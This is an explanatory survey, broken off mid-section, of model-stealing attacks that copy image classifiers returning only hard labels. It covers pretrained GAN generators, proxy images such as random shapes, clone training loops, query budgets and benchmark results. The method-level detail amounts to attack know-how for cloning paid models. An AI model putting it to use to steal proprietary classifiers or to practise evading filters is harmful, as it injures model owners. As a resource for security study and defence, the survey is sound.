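# Model stealing from hard labels with pretrained generators

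## The setting: a classifier that answers with one label

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but not inspect. The attacker sends the model inputs, collects the answers and trains a second model to answer the same way. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one class, such as "frog" or "truck", from a fixed list. The classifier under attack is the victim model, and the copy is the clone model, which papers also call the substitute, surrogate or student.

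Companies rent out such classifiers over the internet and charge by the query. Google's prediction service charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries in 2016, so a million answers would have cost at least $500 (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*). Stealing is fairly easy when the attacker has pictures like those the victim learned from and the victim replies with a probability for every class, but much harder when the attacker has no such pictures and the victim replies with only the name of a class. One line of research replaces the missing pictures with the output of an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. The attacker trains the generator on photographs of unrelated things, or even on drawings of random shapes, and then sends the pictures it generates to the victim.

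### What the attacker wants, and has

Tramèr and colleagues give three reasons for wanting a clone. The attacker can query it for free instead of paying for the victim's answers. It may leak information about private training data, because many attacks on that data work better when the attacker can inspect the model's internals. If the victim is a filter for something like spam or malware, the attacker can also use the clone to practise evading it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, still describe extraction as a step towards recovering training data and building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

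Whether an attack works depends on which of these purposes the clone is for. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind, using only the labels it returned. Their better clone got 81.20% of test digits right, against roughly 95% for the victim, yet 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on it also fooled the victim. Another clone, built with 6,400 queries starting from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a trackpad, reached 67.00% accuracy, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the victim. Neither clone was accurate enough to replace a paid digit reader. Some papers report the clone's accuracy, while others report its agreement with the victim, meaning the share of test images on which the two give the same answer.

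Researchers usually assume that the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can reach the model only through its query interface. The attacker cannot see the victim's weights, architecture, training images or gradients (the numbers that show how a small change to each pixel would change the output). *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes that the attacker also does not know what the classes mean. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the attacker's resources as computing power, time, perhaps some substitute data, and a query budget, which is the number of images the victim will label. Prices and rate limits restrict this budget, and Papernot and colleagues point out that the risk of discovery does too, because a large number of queries is easy to notice.

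Experiments often make the attack easier than it would be under this threat model. Researchers often give the clone the same architecture as the victim, which a real attacker would have to guess. Across the nine clones that Papernot and colleagues compared, the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassified ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and it was highest for the clone with the victim's architecture. They nonetheless call the effect of architecture limited.

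### What one answer can carry

Given an image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ probabilities $p_1(x), \dots, p_K(x)$ that sum to one. A soft label is the whole list. A hard label is only the position of the largest entry:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i \, p_i(x)$$

How often real services return only hard labels is less clear than the literature suggests. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) states that most interfaces give access to only the top label, but four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 also returned confidence scores. The hard-label case matters either way, because withholding the probabilities is the most obvious step for a provider worried about model stealing.

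A hard label carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits over 10 classes and $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits over 100. An attacker reaches these limits only if the answers are spread evenly over the classes. If half of the answers name one of 10 classes and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the average answer carries about 2.6 bits. If every query returns "frog", the answers carry no information. An answer also adds no information if the clone could already have predicted it.

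A soft label also ranks the classes below the top one. With 10 classes, the other nine can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so the ranking can add up to 18.5 bits. With 100 classes, it can add up to about 518 bits. Real rankings carry much less information because some orders are far more likely than others. For example, a classifier shown a picture of a cat will nearly always rank "dog" above "truck". However, the probabilities themselves add information that these figures don't include.

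A logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, computes the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$ from an input $x$ with $d$ components. This rearranges to $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$. Each returned probability therefore gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns, $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ suitable queries recover the model exactly. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to match such models on over 99% of tested inputs. For models with more than two classes, they needed up to 100 times as many queries with labels alone as with probabilities.

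Deep networks do not reduce to equations like that, but knowledge distillation, the training of a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher", shows the value of their soft labels. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) dates the idea to 2006, and the standard form comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). In the 2015 paper's example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio holds information about how the classifier generalises. Because such probabilities are so small, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them, to make the probabilities more even. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test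 errors when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67.

In another experiment in the same paper, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized most of the 3s in the test set, and it recognized 98.6% of them after they adjusted a single number, its bias against that class. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Hard labels on the same images would almost never have included a 3, so the student would have had almost nothing to learn from. An attacker who gets only hard labels has the same problem with every class that never appears among the labels returned.

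Model stealing is distillation without the cooperation of the teacher's owner, and it usually uses the same training penalty, cross-entropy. For a hard label $y$, the penalty is $-\log q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability the clone gives to class $y$. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. For a soft label, the penalty is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ is the victim's probability for class $i$. In both cases (at temperature 1), the gradient with respect to the clone's raw score for class $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, and a hard label sets $p_i$ to 1 for the returned class and 0 for all the others. The clone therefore gets the same training target from an image that the victim rates 51% cat and 49% dog as from one it rates 99% cat. Small students seem to do worse with hard labels. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*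 (2024), small networks reached higher accuracy with soft labels, and the advantage grew on data that was harder to classify.

### The benchmarks

Most of the published numbers come from a few small datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The victims are mostly convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. AlexNet dates from 2012, and some clones use a slimmer version called AlexNet-half. ResNet, from 2015, adds shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. The number in names like ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 is the number of layers.

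A clone's accuracy is judged against the victim's. In the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, AlexNet victims classify 80% to 82.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and ResNet victims about 94% to 96%, while a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 gets 78.5%. These are toy problems by 2026 standards, and results on them may not carry over to a large commercial classifier.

### Pictures to ask about

An attacker without the victim's training images has to query with something else. Random noise is the easiest option, but when Papernot and colleagues tried it, the clones did not learn. They suspected that noise is too unlike the images the victim was built for. The alternative is proxy data, images the attacker can get that are not the victim's training data. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) calls an attacker "distribution-aware" if the content of these images overlaps with that of the victim's training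 data, and "knowledge-limited" if it does not.

The term "data-free" can be misleading. It means that the attacker has none of the victim's training data, but many attacks described this way still use thousands of other images. Sanyal and colleagues use the term inconsistently. Their overview of earlier work lists Knockoff Nets among the attacks that need data, but a table of results marks it as data-free when it queries a CIFAR-10 victim with photographs from CIFAR-100. Those photographs come from 40 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10, including trees, flowers, furniture and food containers. They still share the resolution and general look of CIFAR-10 images, because both datasets are labelled selections from one larger collection of tiny web images. The term is more accurate for an attack that starts from drawings of random shapes.

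Proxy images can serve directly as queries, or they can train a generator that makes new ones. The usual method is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which sets two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training pushes $D$ to raise the following quantity and $G$ to lower it:

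$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

If the real images $x$ are proxy data, the generator learns to produce images that resemble them. This training does not involve the victim, so it uses no queries.

Once a generator supplies the images, the word "pseudo-label" becomes ambiguous, because it covers any training label that no human gave. Orekondy and colleagues use it for the victim's outputs on their queries, which *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) calls "stolen labels". A clearer name is "returned label", since the image exists first, the victim classifies it, and the clone trains on the result. A pseudo-label can also be an "assigned label", a class that the attacker picks before there is any image. For example, the attacker picks "ship" and trains the generator until its output is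 classified as a ship, usually by the clone, since the victim supplies no gradients. The queries that *D-ADD* (2025) describes as "synthesized by maximizing prediction confidence" are similar. A returned label takes one query and is by definition the victim's output. Assigned labels need no queries but may be wrong, because the victim might classify the same picture as a truck. A clone that trains on them without checking is partly learning from its own predictions.

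### A short history

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that queries alone could copy small models, often exactly, on services run by Amazon and BigML. The same year, Papernot and colleagues attacked deep networks using only labels, starting from a handful of suitable images, though their aim was to fool the victim. In 2018 Correia-Silva and colleagues sent about 3.4 million unrelated photographs to victims that returned only a class. Every clone kept at least 93.7% of its victim's performance, helped by a matching architecture and pretraining. In 2019 Knockoff Nets produced what Orekondy and colleagues call a reasonable copy of a commercial image service for as little as $30. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) explains that the standard form of the attack draws its queries from the large photograph collection ImageNet and assumes that the victim returns every probability. Knockoff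 Nets remains a standard test attack, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it. Later attacks such as MAZE and DFME also relied on probabilities but replaced the photographs with generated images. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), they need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. ZSDB3KD, an early attempt to do without both photographs and probabilities, took 4 billion queries by the count of Sanyal and colleagues. Their own attack, DFMS-HL, cut that to 8 million in 2022 by first training the generator on unrelated or artificial images.

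## Pretraining the generator on unrelated images

### Why noise teaches little

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like television static. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images and that noise fills most of the rest. Photographs have areas of similar colour with sharp edges between them, and coarse patterns account for more of their contrast than fine ones. Random pixels lack this structure. A classifier still has to assign them a class, but its choice may depend on quirks of the network that have little to do with how it tells a cat from a dog.

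*Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) used only noise as queries, together with the victim's full probabilities. This works badly against classifiers of photographs. In the experiments of *MAZE* (2020), a clone trained on a CIFAR-10 victim's outputs for noise classified 10.00% of test images correctly, no better than guessing. Clones of some simpler victims did better, reaching 37.59% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and 77.68% on SVHN's house numbers.

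Part of the trouble is that most of the victim's answers fall into a few classes. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, measured this with entropy, which for ten classes peaks at $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all are equally common. A CIFAR-10 victim's answers to noise had an entropy of 1.20, about what three equally common classes would give, and the clone reached 32.8%. With photographs from CIFAR-100, the entropy was 2.16 and the clone reached 88.8%. Realistic pictures don't help if the victim assigns them to only a few classes. With celebrity faces from CelebA, the entropy was 1.05 and the clone reached only 18.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that spreading the answers across classes is the key to a good clone, though their SVHN result doesn't quite fit, because its entropy was slightly lower than that of noise but its clone was slightly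 better (36.9%).

Lines and corners seem to matter too. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained students on a CIFAR-10 teacher's full probabilities for artificial images. They picked images so that the teacher's answers covered the classes as evenly as possible, and heavily distorted and blended those images during training. Even with this help, a student trained on noise reached only 69.24% accuracy, while one trained on drawings of random shapes reached 92.08%.

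### From DeGAN to DFMS-HL

A generator trained on real images already produces edges, smooth areas and plausible colours. This learned tendency to produce realistic features is called its image prior. The attacker then only has to search among such images for ones that get useful answers from the victim model.

Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *DeGAN*, developed the idea for a different purpose. One of their examples is a hospital classifier trained on a large collection of CT scans that the owner could not keep. Years later the owner wants a smaller version for a handheld device and has only a month of recent scans from one hospital, perhaps all of healthy patients. DeGAN trains a generator on such proxy data, with the old classifier as a third player beside the generator and the discriminator. If $y = C(G(z))$ is the classifier's list of probabilities for a generated image and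 $H$ stands for entropy, the generator's training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\right] + \lambda_e \, \mathbb{E}_z\left[H(y)\right] - \lambda_d \, H\left(\mathbb{E}_z[y]\right)$$

The first term keeps the images close to the proxy data. The second favours images that the classifier confidently assigns to one class, and the third favours an even spread over the classes. The constants $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_d$ set the weights of the second and third terms, and Addepalli and colleagues suggest a low or even zero $\lambda_e$ when the proxy data is already close to the original.

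Lowering the second and third terms takes gradients through the classifier, which the owner of a model can compute and a black-box attacker cannot.

DeGAN's experiments separate the effect of the proxy images from that of the classifier. The teacher was an AlexNet with 83.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the student was an AlexNet-half. Addepalli and colleagues trained the student on the proxy images, on the output of an ordinary GAN trained on those images, and on DeGAN's output. The row for ten classes averages five random draws.

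| Proxy data | Number of images | Proxy images directly | Ordinary GAN | DeGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 CIFAR-100 classes | 45,000 | 74.58% | 66.24% | 80.55% |
| 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 20,000 | 65.78% | 66.13% | 76.32% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 5,000 | 46.8% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| 6 background classes (road, cloud, forest, mountain, plain, sea) | 3,000 | 36.44% | 39.44% | 59.53% |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 45.18% | 26.50% | 55.05% |
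| Random noise | – | 11.63% | 10.09% | 23.26% |

The ordinary GAN was a large improvement only in the ten-class row, probably because 5,000 pictures are too few to train on directly and the GAN can produce endless variations of them. With 45,000 pictures, the GAN made the student worse. So an image prior is of limited use until something steers the generator towards the victim's classes. Steering is also of limited use without an image prior. With noise as proxy data (last row), the student reached only 23.26%, even with full access to the classifier's gradients.

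Later attacks did not need the victim's gradients. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed pretrained generator, but its search for good images needs the victim's probabilities. DFMS-HL, by Sanyal and colleagues, including two of DeGAN's four researchers, needs only hard labels. It drops the confidence term and computes the class-diversity term on the clone, whose gradients the attacker has. The clone is a poor substitute for the victim at first, but it improves as it and the generator train in turn.

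### The adversarial loss

DeGAN and DFMS-HL both use a DCGAN, the convolutional form of GAN introduced in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015). In DFMS-HL, the generator uses up to five layers to turn a list of random numbers into a 32-by-32 image, and a final function keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. The discriminator uses five convolutional layers to reduce an image to a single probability.

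The adversarial loss is the GAN formula given earlier, with proxy images as the real images. Its first part, $\mathcal{L}_{real}$, is the average of $\log D(x)$ over proxy images. Its second part, $\mathcal{L}_{fake}$, is the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ over generated images.

Each round of training updates the discriminator to raise the sum of the two parts, then updates the generator to lower $\mathcal{L}_{fake}$, the only part that depends on it. If the discriminator gives proxy images 0.9 and generated images 0.1, both parts equal $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on either kind, both parts fall to $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the training images at the optimum of this game.

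A generator that perfectly matched the proxy set would only produce more flowers and furniture, so DFMS-HL uses the pretrained DCGAN as a starting point. The adversarial loss still applies during the attack and limits how far the class-diversity loss can move the generated images away from the proxy set.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Supplementary for Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, tested this by stopping the discriminator's updates. With drawings of shapes as proxy data and an AlexNet victim with 80.18% accuracy, the clone's accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06%, and the generated images degenerated within a few dozen passes. A frozen discriminator keeps missing the same flaws, and the generator probably moved toward images with those flaws. The experiment shows that the adversarial loss matters during the attack, but it doesn't measure the value of the pretraining.

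Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring that, using a variant of the attack in which the victim returns probabilities. They skipped the initial training of both generator and clone and began by alternating between the two. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.6% to 84.9%, but it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the generator. Their own attack uses no proxy images, only a loss that spreads the generated images over the classes, and it reached 88.5% with the same 20 million queries. When the victim returns probabilities and the query budget is that large, the prior seems to add about one percentage point of accuracy.

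Pretraining may help much more with hard labels, but the evidence is indirect. ZSDB3KD, an earlier hard-label attack that uses no proxy images, produced a clone with 50.18% accuracy against a ResNet-18 victim. DFMS-HL reached 85.92% against a similar victim, using shapes as proxy data, but the two attacks also differ in many other ways.

### The proxy images

Sanyal and colleagues compared four main proxy sets for a CIFAR-10 victim. The largest selection from CIFAR-100 has the 40 classes that DeGAN also used. A smaller one has ten of those: plate, rose, castle, keyboard, house, forest, road, television, bottle and wardrobe. A third set is SVHN.

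The fourth set consists of 50,000 drawings made by a short program. It places 50 triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses at random on a plain canvas of 100 by 100 pixels, blurs the result and shrinks it to 32 by 32. Half the drawings have large shapes (20 to 50 pixels across) and half have small ones (5 to 10 pixels). Against a ResNet-18 victim with 93.65% accuracy, Sanyal and colleagues got a clone with 56.30% accuracy from small shapes alone, 80.34% from large shapes alone and 85.92% from both.

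Small shapes may do so badly because shrinking leaves them only two or three pixels wide, so the blurred drawings look more like a speckled texture than a picture of objects. Large shapes end up 6 to 16 pixels wide and overlap heavily, which gives long edges and objects that partly hide each other. Research on natural images offers a plausible explanation for why the mix beats both. In the "dead leaves" model, random shapes fall on top of one another until they cover the canvas. Baradad and colleagues draw the sizes from a distribution with many small shapes and few large ones, and the resulting images share basic statistics with photographs, including the balance between coarse and fine patterns. *VibrantLeaves* (2025) likewise states that dead leaves whose sizes follow a scaling law reproduce two basic properties of natural images, their edges and their similar look at different scales.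 Mixing large and small shapes crudely approximates this distribution of sizes with just two.

Colour made little difference to the final clone's accuracy. Against the AlexNet victim, it was 67.03% with grey drawings and 65.84% with coloured ones. The initial clone was more accurate with grey drawings (44.57% against 37.31%), and the victim's labels for them were spread more evenly across the classes. Sanyal and colleagues also observed that the generated shapes merge as training goes on, until some images resemble an object in front of a background. They take this as a sign that the generator is learning properties of the victim's training data, which is possible, but they judged the images by eye.

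### Results by proxy set

The table gives the accuracy of DFMS-HL's clones on CIFAR-10 after about 8 million queries. The clone is a ResNet-18 for the ResNet victims and an AlexNet-half for the AlexNet victim.

| Proxy data | ResNet-34 victim (95.59%) | ResNet-18 victim (about 93.7%) | AlexNet victim (82.52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% | 90.51% | 76.02% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% | 83.37% | 71.36% |
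| SVHN | 84.83% | – | – |
| Drawings of shapes | 84.51% | 85.92% | 65.70% |

The main paper lists the SVHN figure under a ResNet-18 victim, but the supplement lists it under a ResNet-34. The supplement is probably right, because the same row of the main paper's table gives 84.51% for shapes, which is the ResNet-34 result. That row also gives a clone accuracy of 85.82% with CelebA's faces as proxy data.

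The 40 classes clearly give the best results for every victim, but the order of the other sets is much less certain. Compared with the shapes, ten classes score one point higher against the ResNet-34, two and a half points lower against the ResNet-18 and more than five points higher against the AlexNet. The choice of the ten classes matters too. In DeGAN's five random draws from the same 40 classes, the student's accuracy ranged from 66.95% to 76.63%, while Sanyal and colleagues list only one draw. Differences of about a point between ten classes, SVHN and shapes therefore mean very little.

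Faces and house numbers work much better as pretraining material than as queries. Used directly as queries in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, they gave clones with 18.4% and 36.9% accuracy, even when the victim model returned probabilities. As proxy data for DFMS-HL's generator, they gave about 85%. The two setups differ in other ways, including the number of distinct queries, but a steered generator can evidently make useful images from material that is nearly useless when used directly.

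### How unrelated the images are

Sanyal and colleagues call the 40 CIFAR-100 classes "unrelated" to CIFAR-10, and the classes are unrelated in content, but the two datasets share a source, a resolution and a photographic style. Addepalli and colleagues, who first picked the 40 classes, call CIFAR-100 a related dataset for this reason. An attacker who holds such images knows a good deal about what the victim's inputs look like, so the 92.06% is not strictly a result for unrelated images.

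SVHN and the drawn shapes are a fairer test. SVHN's images are photographs of the right size, but they show only digits on walls and doors. The shapes share only their size with CIFAR-10. Clones trained with either set still reach nearly 85% accuracy, or about 88% of the victim's accuracy. So the attack on a ten-class victim works without related images, but the clones are less accurate. The clone trained with shapes misclassifies 15.5% of the test images, compared with 7.9% for the clone trained with the 40 classes.

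The ten-class result suggests that this gap comes more from variety than from a shared source and style. Those ten classes have exactly the same source, resolution and style as the 40, but only a quarter of the classes and a quarter of the images, and they do about as well as digits or drawings. A clean test would need varied photographs from a different source. Results for a Fashion-MNIST victim also suggest that variety matters, but that it is not the only factor. Sanyal and colleagues' clone reached 92.26% with Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) as proxy data and 81.98% with CIFAR-10. However, Imagenette, which like CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, gave 90.06%.

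The shapes work poorly when the victim has 100 classes. Against a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.52% accuracy, the DFMS-HL clone reached 72.83% with CIFAR-10 as proxy data (93% of the victim's accuracy) but only 43.56% with shapes (55%), after 10 million queries each. The better result again relies on related images, and Addepalli and colleagues count automobiles and trucks as classes common to both datasets.

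Random shapes can teach a 100-class model more than that. Frank and Davis used 50,000 such drawings to distill a CIFAR-100 teacher with 77.45% accuracy, and the student reached 66.02%. The student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which may explain much of the difference. The teacher's answers to the drawings were about as uneven as if it had used only 41 of the 100 classes. As in the experiment with the missing 3s, a student can learn about rarely named classes from probabilities but learns little about them from hard labels. But Frank and Davis did not repeat the experiment with hard labels, and their teacher, drawings and training all differ from those of DFMS-HL.

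They did try hard labels on CIFAR-10, using richer artificial images, which were abstract patterns from 1,089 small graphics programs called shaders. The student reached 94.02% with probabilities and 91.68% with only the top class. Frank and Davis used no generator, and argue that none is necessary if the images are varied enough and cover all the classes. The 91.68% is well above DFMS-HL's 84.51% with shapes and close to its best result with photographs. However, the comparison favours the shaders because they used more queries. The teacher labelled freshly distorted images in each of 400 passes over 50,000 pictures, which would take an attacker 20 million queries, against DFMS-HL's 8 million.

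If the shapes are the weak point, better artificial images might help. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Frank and Davis used the full probabilities from a teacher with 65.66% accuracy. They got students with accuracies of 28.03% from shapes, 56.89% from shaders and 59.44% from photographs of other classes. The shaders, which add texture, did far better than the shapes and came within three points of the photographs.

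## Training the clone and the generator from returned labels

A pretrained generator produces plausible images but holds no information about the victim. DFMS-HL trains the clone on the labels the victim returns, and uses the clone to steer the generator towards classes that have come up too rarely. Because the two networks depend on each other, Sanyal and colleagues first bring each to a usable state, then alternate between training the two.

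### The steps in order

The victim first labels 50,000 images, a mix of proxy images and pictures from the pretrained generator. An initial clone then trains on these labelled images for 200 epochs (passes over the data). It reaches 37% to 45% accuracy and is the weak clone from the comparison of grey and coloured drawings.

The generator is trained next. It turns random numbers into a batch of images, which go to the clone and the discriminator. The clone's outputs show how evenly the batch covers the classes, and the discriminator's outputs show how closely the images resemble the proxy data. Updating the generator's weights improves both, and another update makes the discriminator better at telling generated images from proxy images. The clone's weights stay fixed. This step sends no queries to the victim, however long it lasts.

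Sanyal and colleagues then discard the initial clone and train a new one from scratch on images from the tuned generator, using another 50,000 queries. Starting over probably helps because the initial clone learned from unbalanced labels. In an experiment with shapes and an AlexNet victim, very few of the pretrained generator's images fell into classes 1, 4 and 6 (automobiles, deer and frogs in CIFAR-10's usual numbering).

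From here on, each round updates the generator and discriminator once with the clone fixed, then updates the clone once with the other two fixed. Only the clone's update requires querying the victim, which labels a new batch of generated images. The rounds continue until the query budget runs out.

| Step | Images used | Networks updated | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial clone | Proxy images and generated images | Clone | 50,000 |
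| Generator tuning | Generated images, with proxy images for comparison | Generator and discriminator | None |
| Fresh clone | Images from the tuned generator | New clone | 50,000 |
| Alternation, first half of a round | Generated images, with proxy images for comparison | Generator and discriminator | None |
| Alternation, second half of a round | A new batch of generated images | Clone | One per image |

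The published pseudocode mistakenly trains the discriminator to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{real} + \mathcal{L}_{fake}$, which would make it worse at its task. In the paper's min-max formula, the discriminator maximizes this sum, as in an ordinary GAN.

### The query count

If the alternation lasts $E$ epochs and the proxy set holds $N_P$ images, the victim labels $N_P$ generated images per epoch. Adding the two clones trained beforehand, with $n_C$ queries each, gives

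$$\text{total queries} = 2\,n_C + E \cdot N_P$$

With $n_C = 50{,}000$, a proxy set of 50,000 drawings and 150 epochs, the total is $100{,}000 + 7{,}500{,}000 = 7.6$ million queries. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Sanyal and colleagues limited the alternation alone to 8 million queries. With batches of 256 images, the size several later attacks use, 7.5 million queries would allow about 29,000 rounds.

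The count of 7.6 million queries is right only if the attacker queries the target once for each early image, then stores the label and reuses it. Training the initial clone for 200 epochs takes 50,000 queries if every epoch uses the same images, but 10 million if each epoch uses new ones. The paper is somewhat ambiguous about whether images are reused, because it uses the symbol $n_C$ for both a number of queries and a number of epochs, and its pseudocode draws new random numbers at every step of training the fresh clone.

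The length of an epoch also depends on the size of the proxy set. Ten classes of CIFAR-100 contain 5,000 images, so by this formula 500 epochs with them take 2.6 million queries, about a third as many as 150 epochs with the drawings.

### What one returned label teaches the clone

The clone's classification loss is the cross-entropy described earlier, averaged over generated images:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[-\log q_{\hat{y}(x)}(x)\right], \qquad x = G(z)$$

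Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label the victim returns for image $x$, and $q_k(x)$ is the clone's probability for class $k$.

Suppose there are three classes, the clone gives an image the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the victim returns class 2. The loss is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. The target is (0, 1, 0), so the gradient on the clone's raw scores is

$$(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.6,\ -0.7,\ 0.1)$$

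Training moves the scores against the gradient, raising the score for class 2 and lowering the other two. Class 1 falls the most because the clone had overrated it the most. If each score moved by exactly the size of its gradient, the probabilities would become (0.32, 0.59, 0.09) and the loss would fall to 0.53. A real update changes the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so it also alters the clone's outputs for other images. Labels on artificial images can therefore improve the clone's answers on photographs.

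The clone learns much less from a label it already predicts, although the query uses as much of the query budget as any other. If the clone gives class 1 a probability of 98% and the victim returns class 1, the largest entry in the gradient is only 0.02.

Later hard-label attacks, including *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), use the same loss, but it isn't always the best choice. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the older attack DFME to hard labels and tried a multi-margin loss, which only requires the returned class to outscore the others by a set amount. This raised DFME's accuracy by around 12% compared with cross-entropy, but lowered the accuracy of the paper's own attack on CIFAR-10.

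### The clone as a stand-in for the victim

The generator is harder to train. Ideally, its loss would depend on the victim's output $V(x)$ for the images it makes. The gradient for the generator's weights $\theta_G$ would then be a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V} \cdot \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

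The middle factor describes how the victim's output changes when the pixels change, and a black-box attacker can't compute it. DFME and MAZE estimate it by altering the image slightly, querying the victim again and comparing the two lists of probabilities. This takes extra queries for every generator update. It also fails with hard labels, because a tiny alteration almost never changes the top class, so the estimate is nearly always zero. In the comparison by Beetham and colleagues, DFME's clone reached 88.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with probabilities and 68.40% with hard labels, even with the more favourable multi-margin loss. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 26.46% to 6.91%.

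DFMS-HL replaces the victim's output in this product with the clone's output $C(x)$. The middle factor becomes $\partial C / \partial x$, which the attacker can compute exactly by backpropagation, without querying the victim, because the attacker owns the clone. The victim's labels still affect the generator, but only indirectly, by changing the clone's weights and therefore the gradients that train the generator.

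The gradients are exact for the clone, but they may point in the wrong direction for the victim. Suppose an early clone spreads a batch evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, while the victim labels as frogs all the images that the clone classifies as cats, dogs, deer or horses. The batch's entropy is 2.30 when computed from the clone's outputs, so the generator receives no correction. The entropy is only 1.50 when computed from the victim's labels, because half the batch is labeled as frogs and four classes are missing.

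The loop can correct an error like this. When the victim labels those images as frogs, the clone learns to do the same, and the imbalance then appears in the clone's outputs. The four missing classes are harder to correct because the clone has no recent examples of them. Its gradients are therefore a poor guide to what a deer should look like, and recovery depends on the generator producing a few deer by accident.

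Researchers disagree about how much a poor early clone harms the attack. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME, 2020) cites a claim from distillation research that the teacher's gradients are "indispensable at the beginning of adversarial training", because the student alone offers too little guidance. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, say only that the class-diversity loss may need a few training iterations to become meaningful. Their results favour the milder view. DisGUIDE starts with a generator and two clones, all with random weights, and uses no proxy images or gradients from the victim. After 8 million hard-label queries it reached 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.51% for DFMS-HL with shapes. So a poor early clone seems to waste queries, but it doesn't ruin the attack.

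Sanyal and colleagues argue that the clone's gradients are an effective substitute for the victim's, because DFMS-HL reached 72.83% on CIFAR-100 and DeGAN, which uses the true gradients, reached 75.62%. The similar accuracies are encouraging, but they don't show that the gradients were similar. Beetham and colleagues measured gradients directly, though for a different loss, which rewards images on which two clones disagree. They computed each image's gradient once with both clones and once with the victim in place of one clone. With hard labels, the clones' gradients were closer to the true ones than DFME's estimates were, for both generated images and real photographs.

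### The class-diversity loss

In DFMS-HL, the clone's gradients reach the generator through a single term, the class-diversity loss. For a batch of $N$ images, let $\alpha_j$ be the clone's average probability for class $j$. The loss is the negative entropy of these averages:

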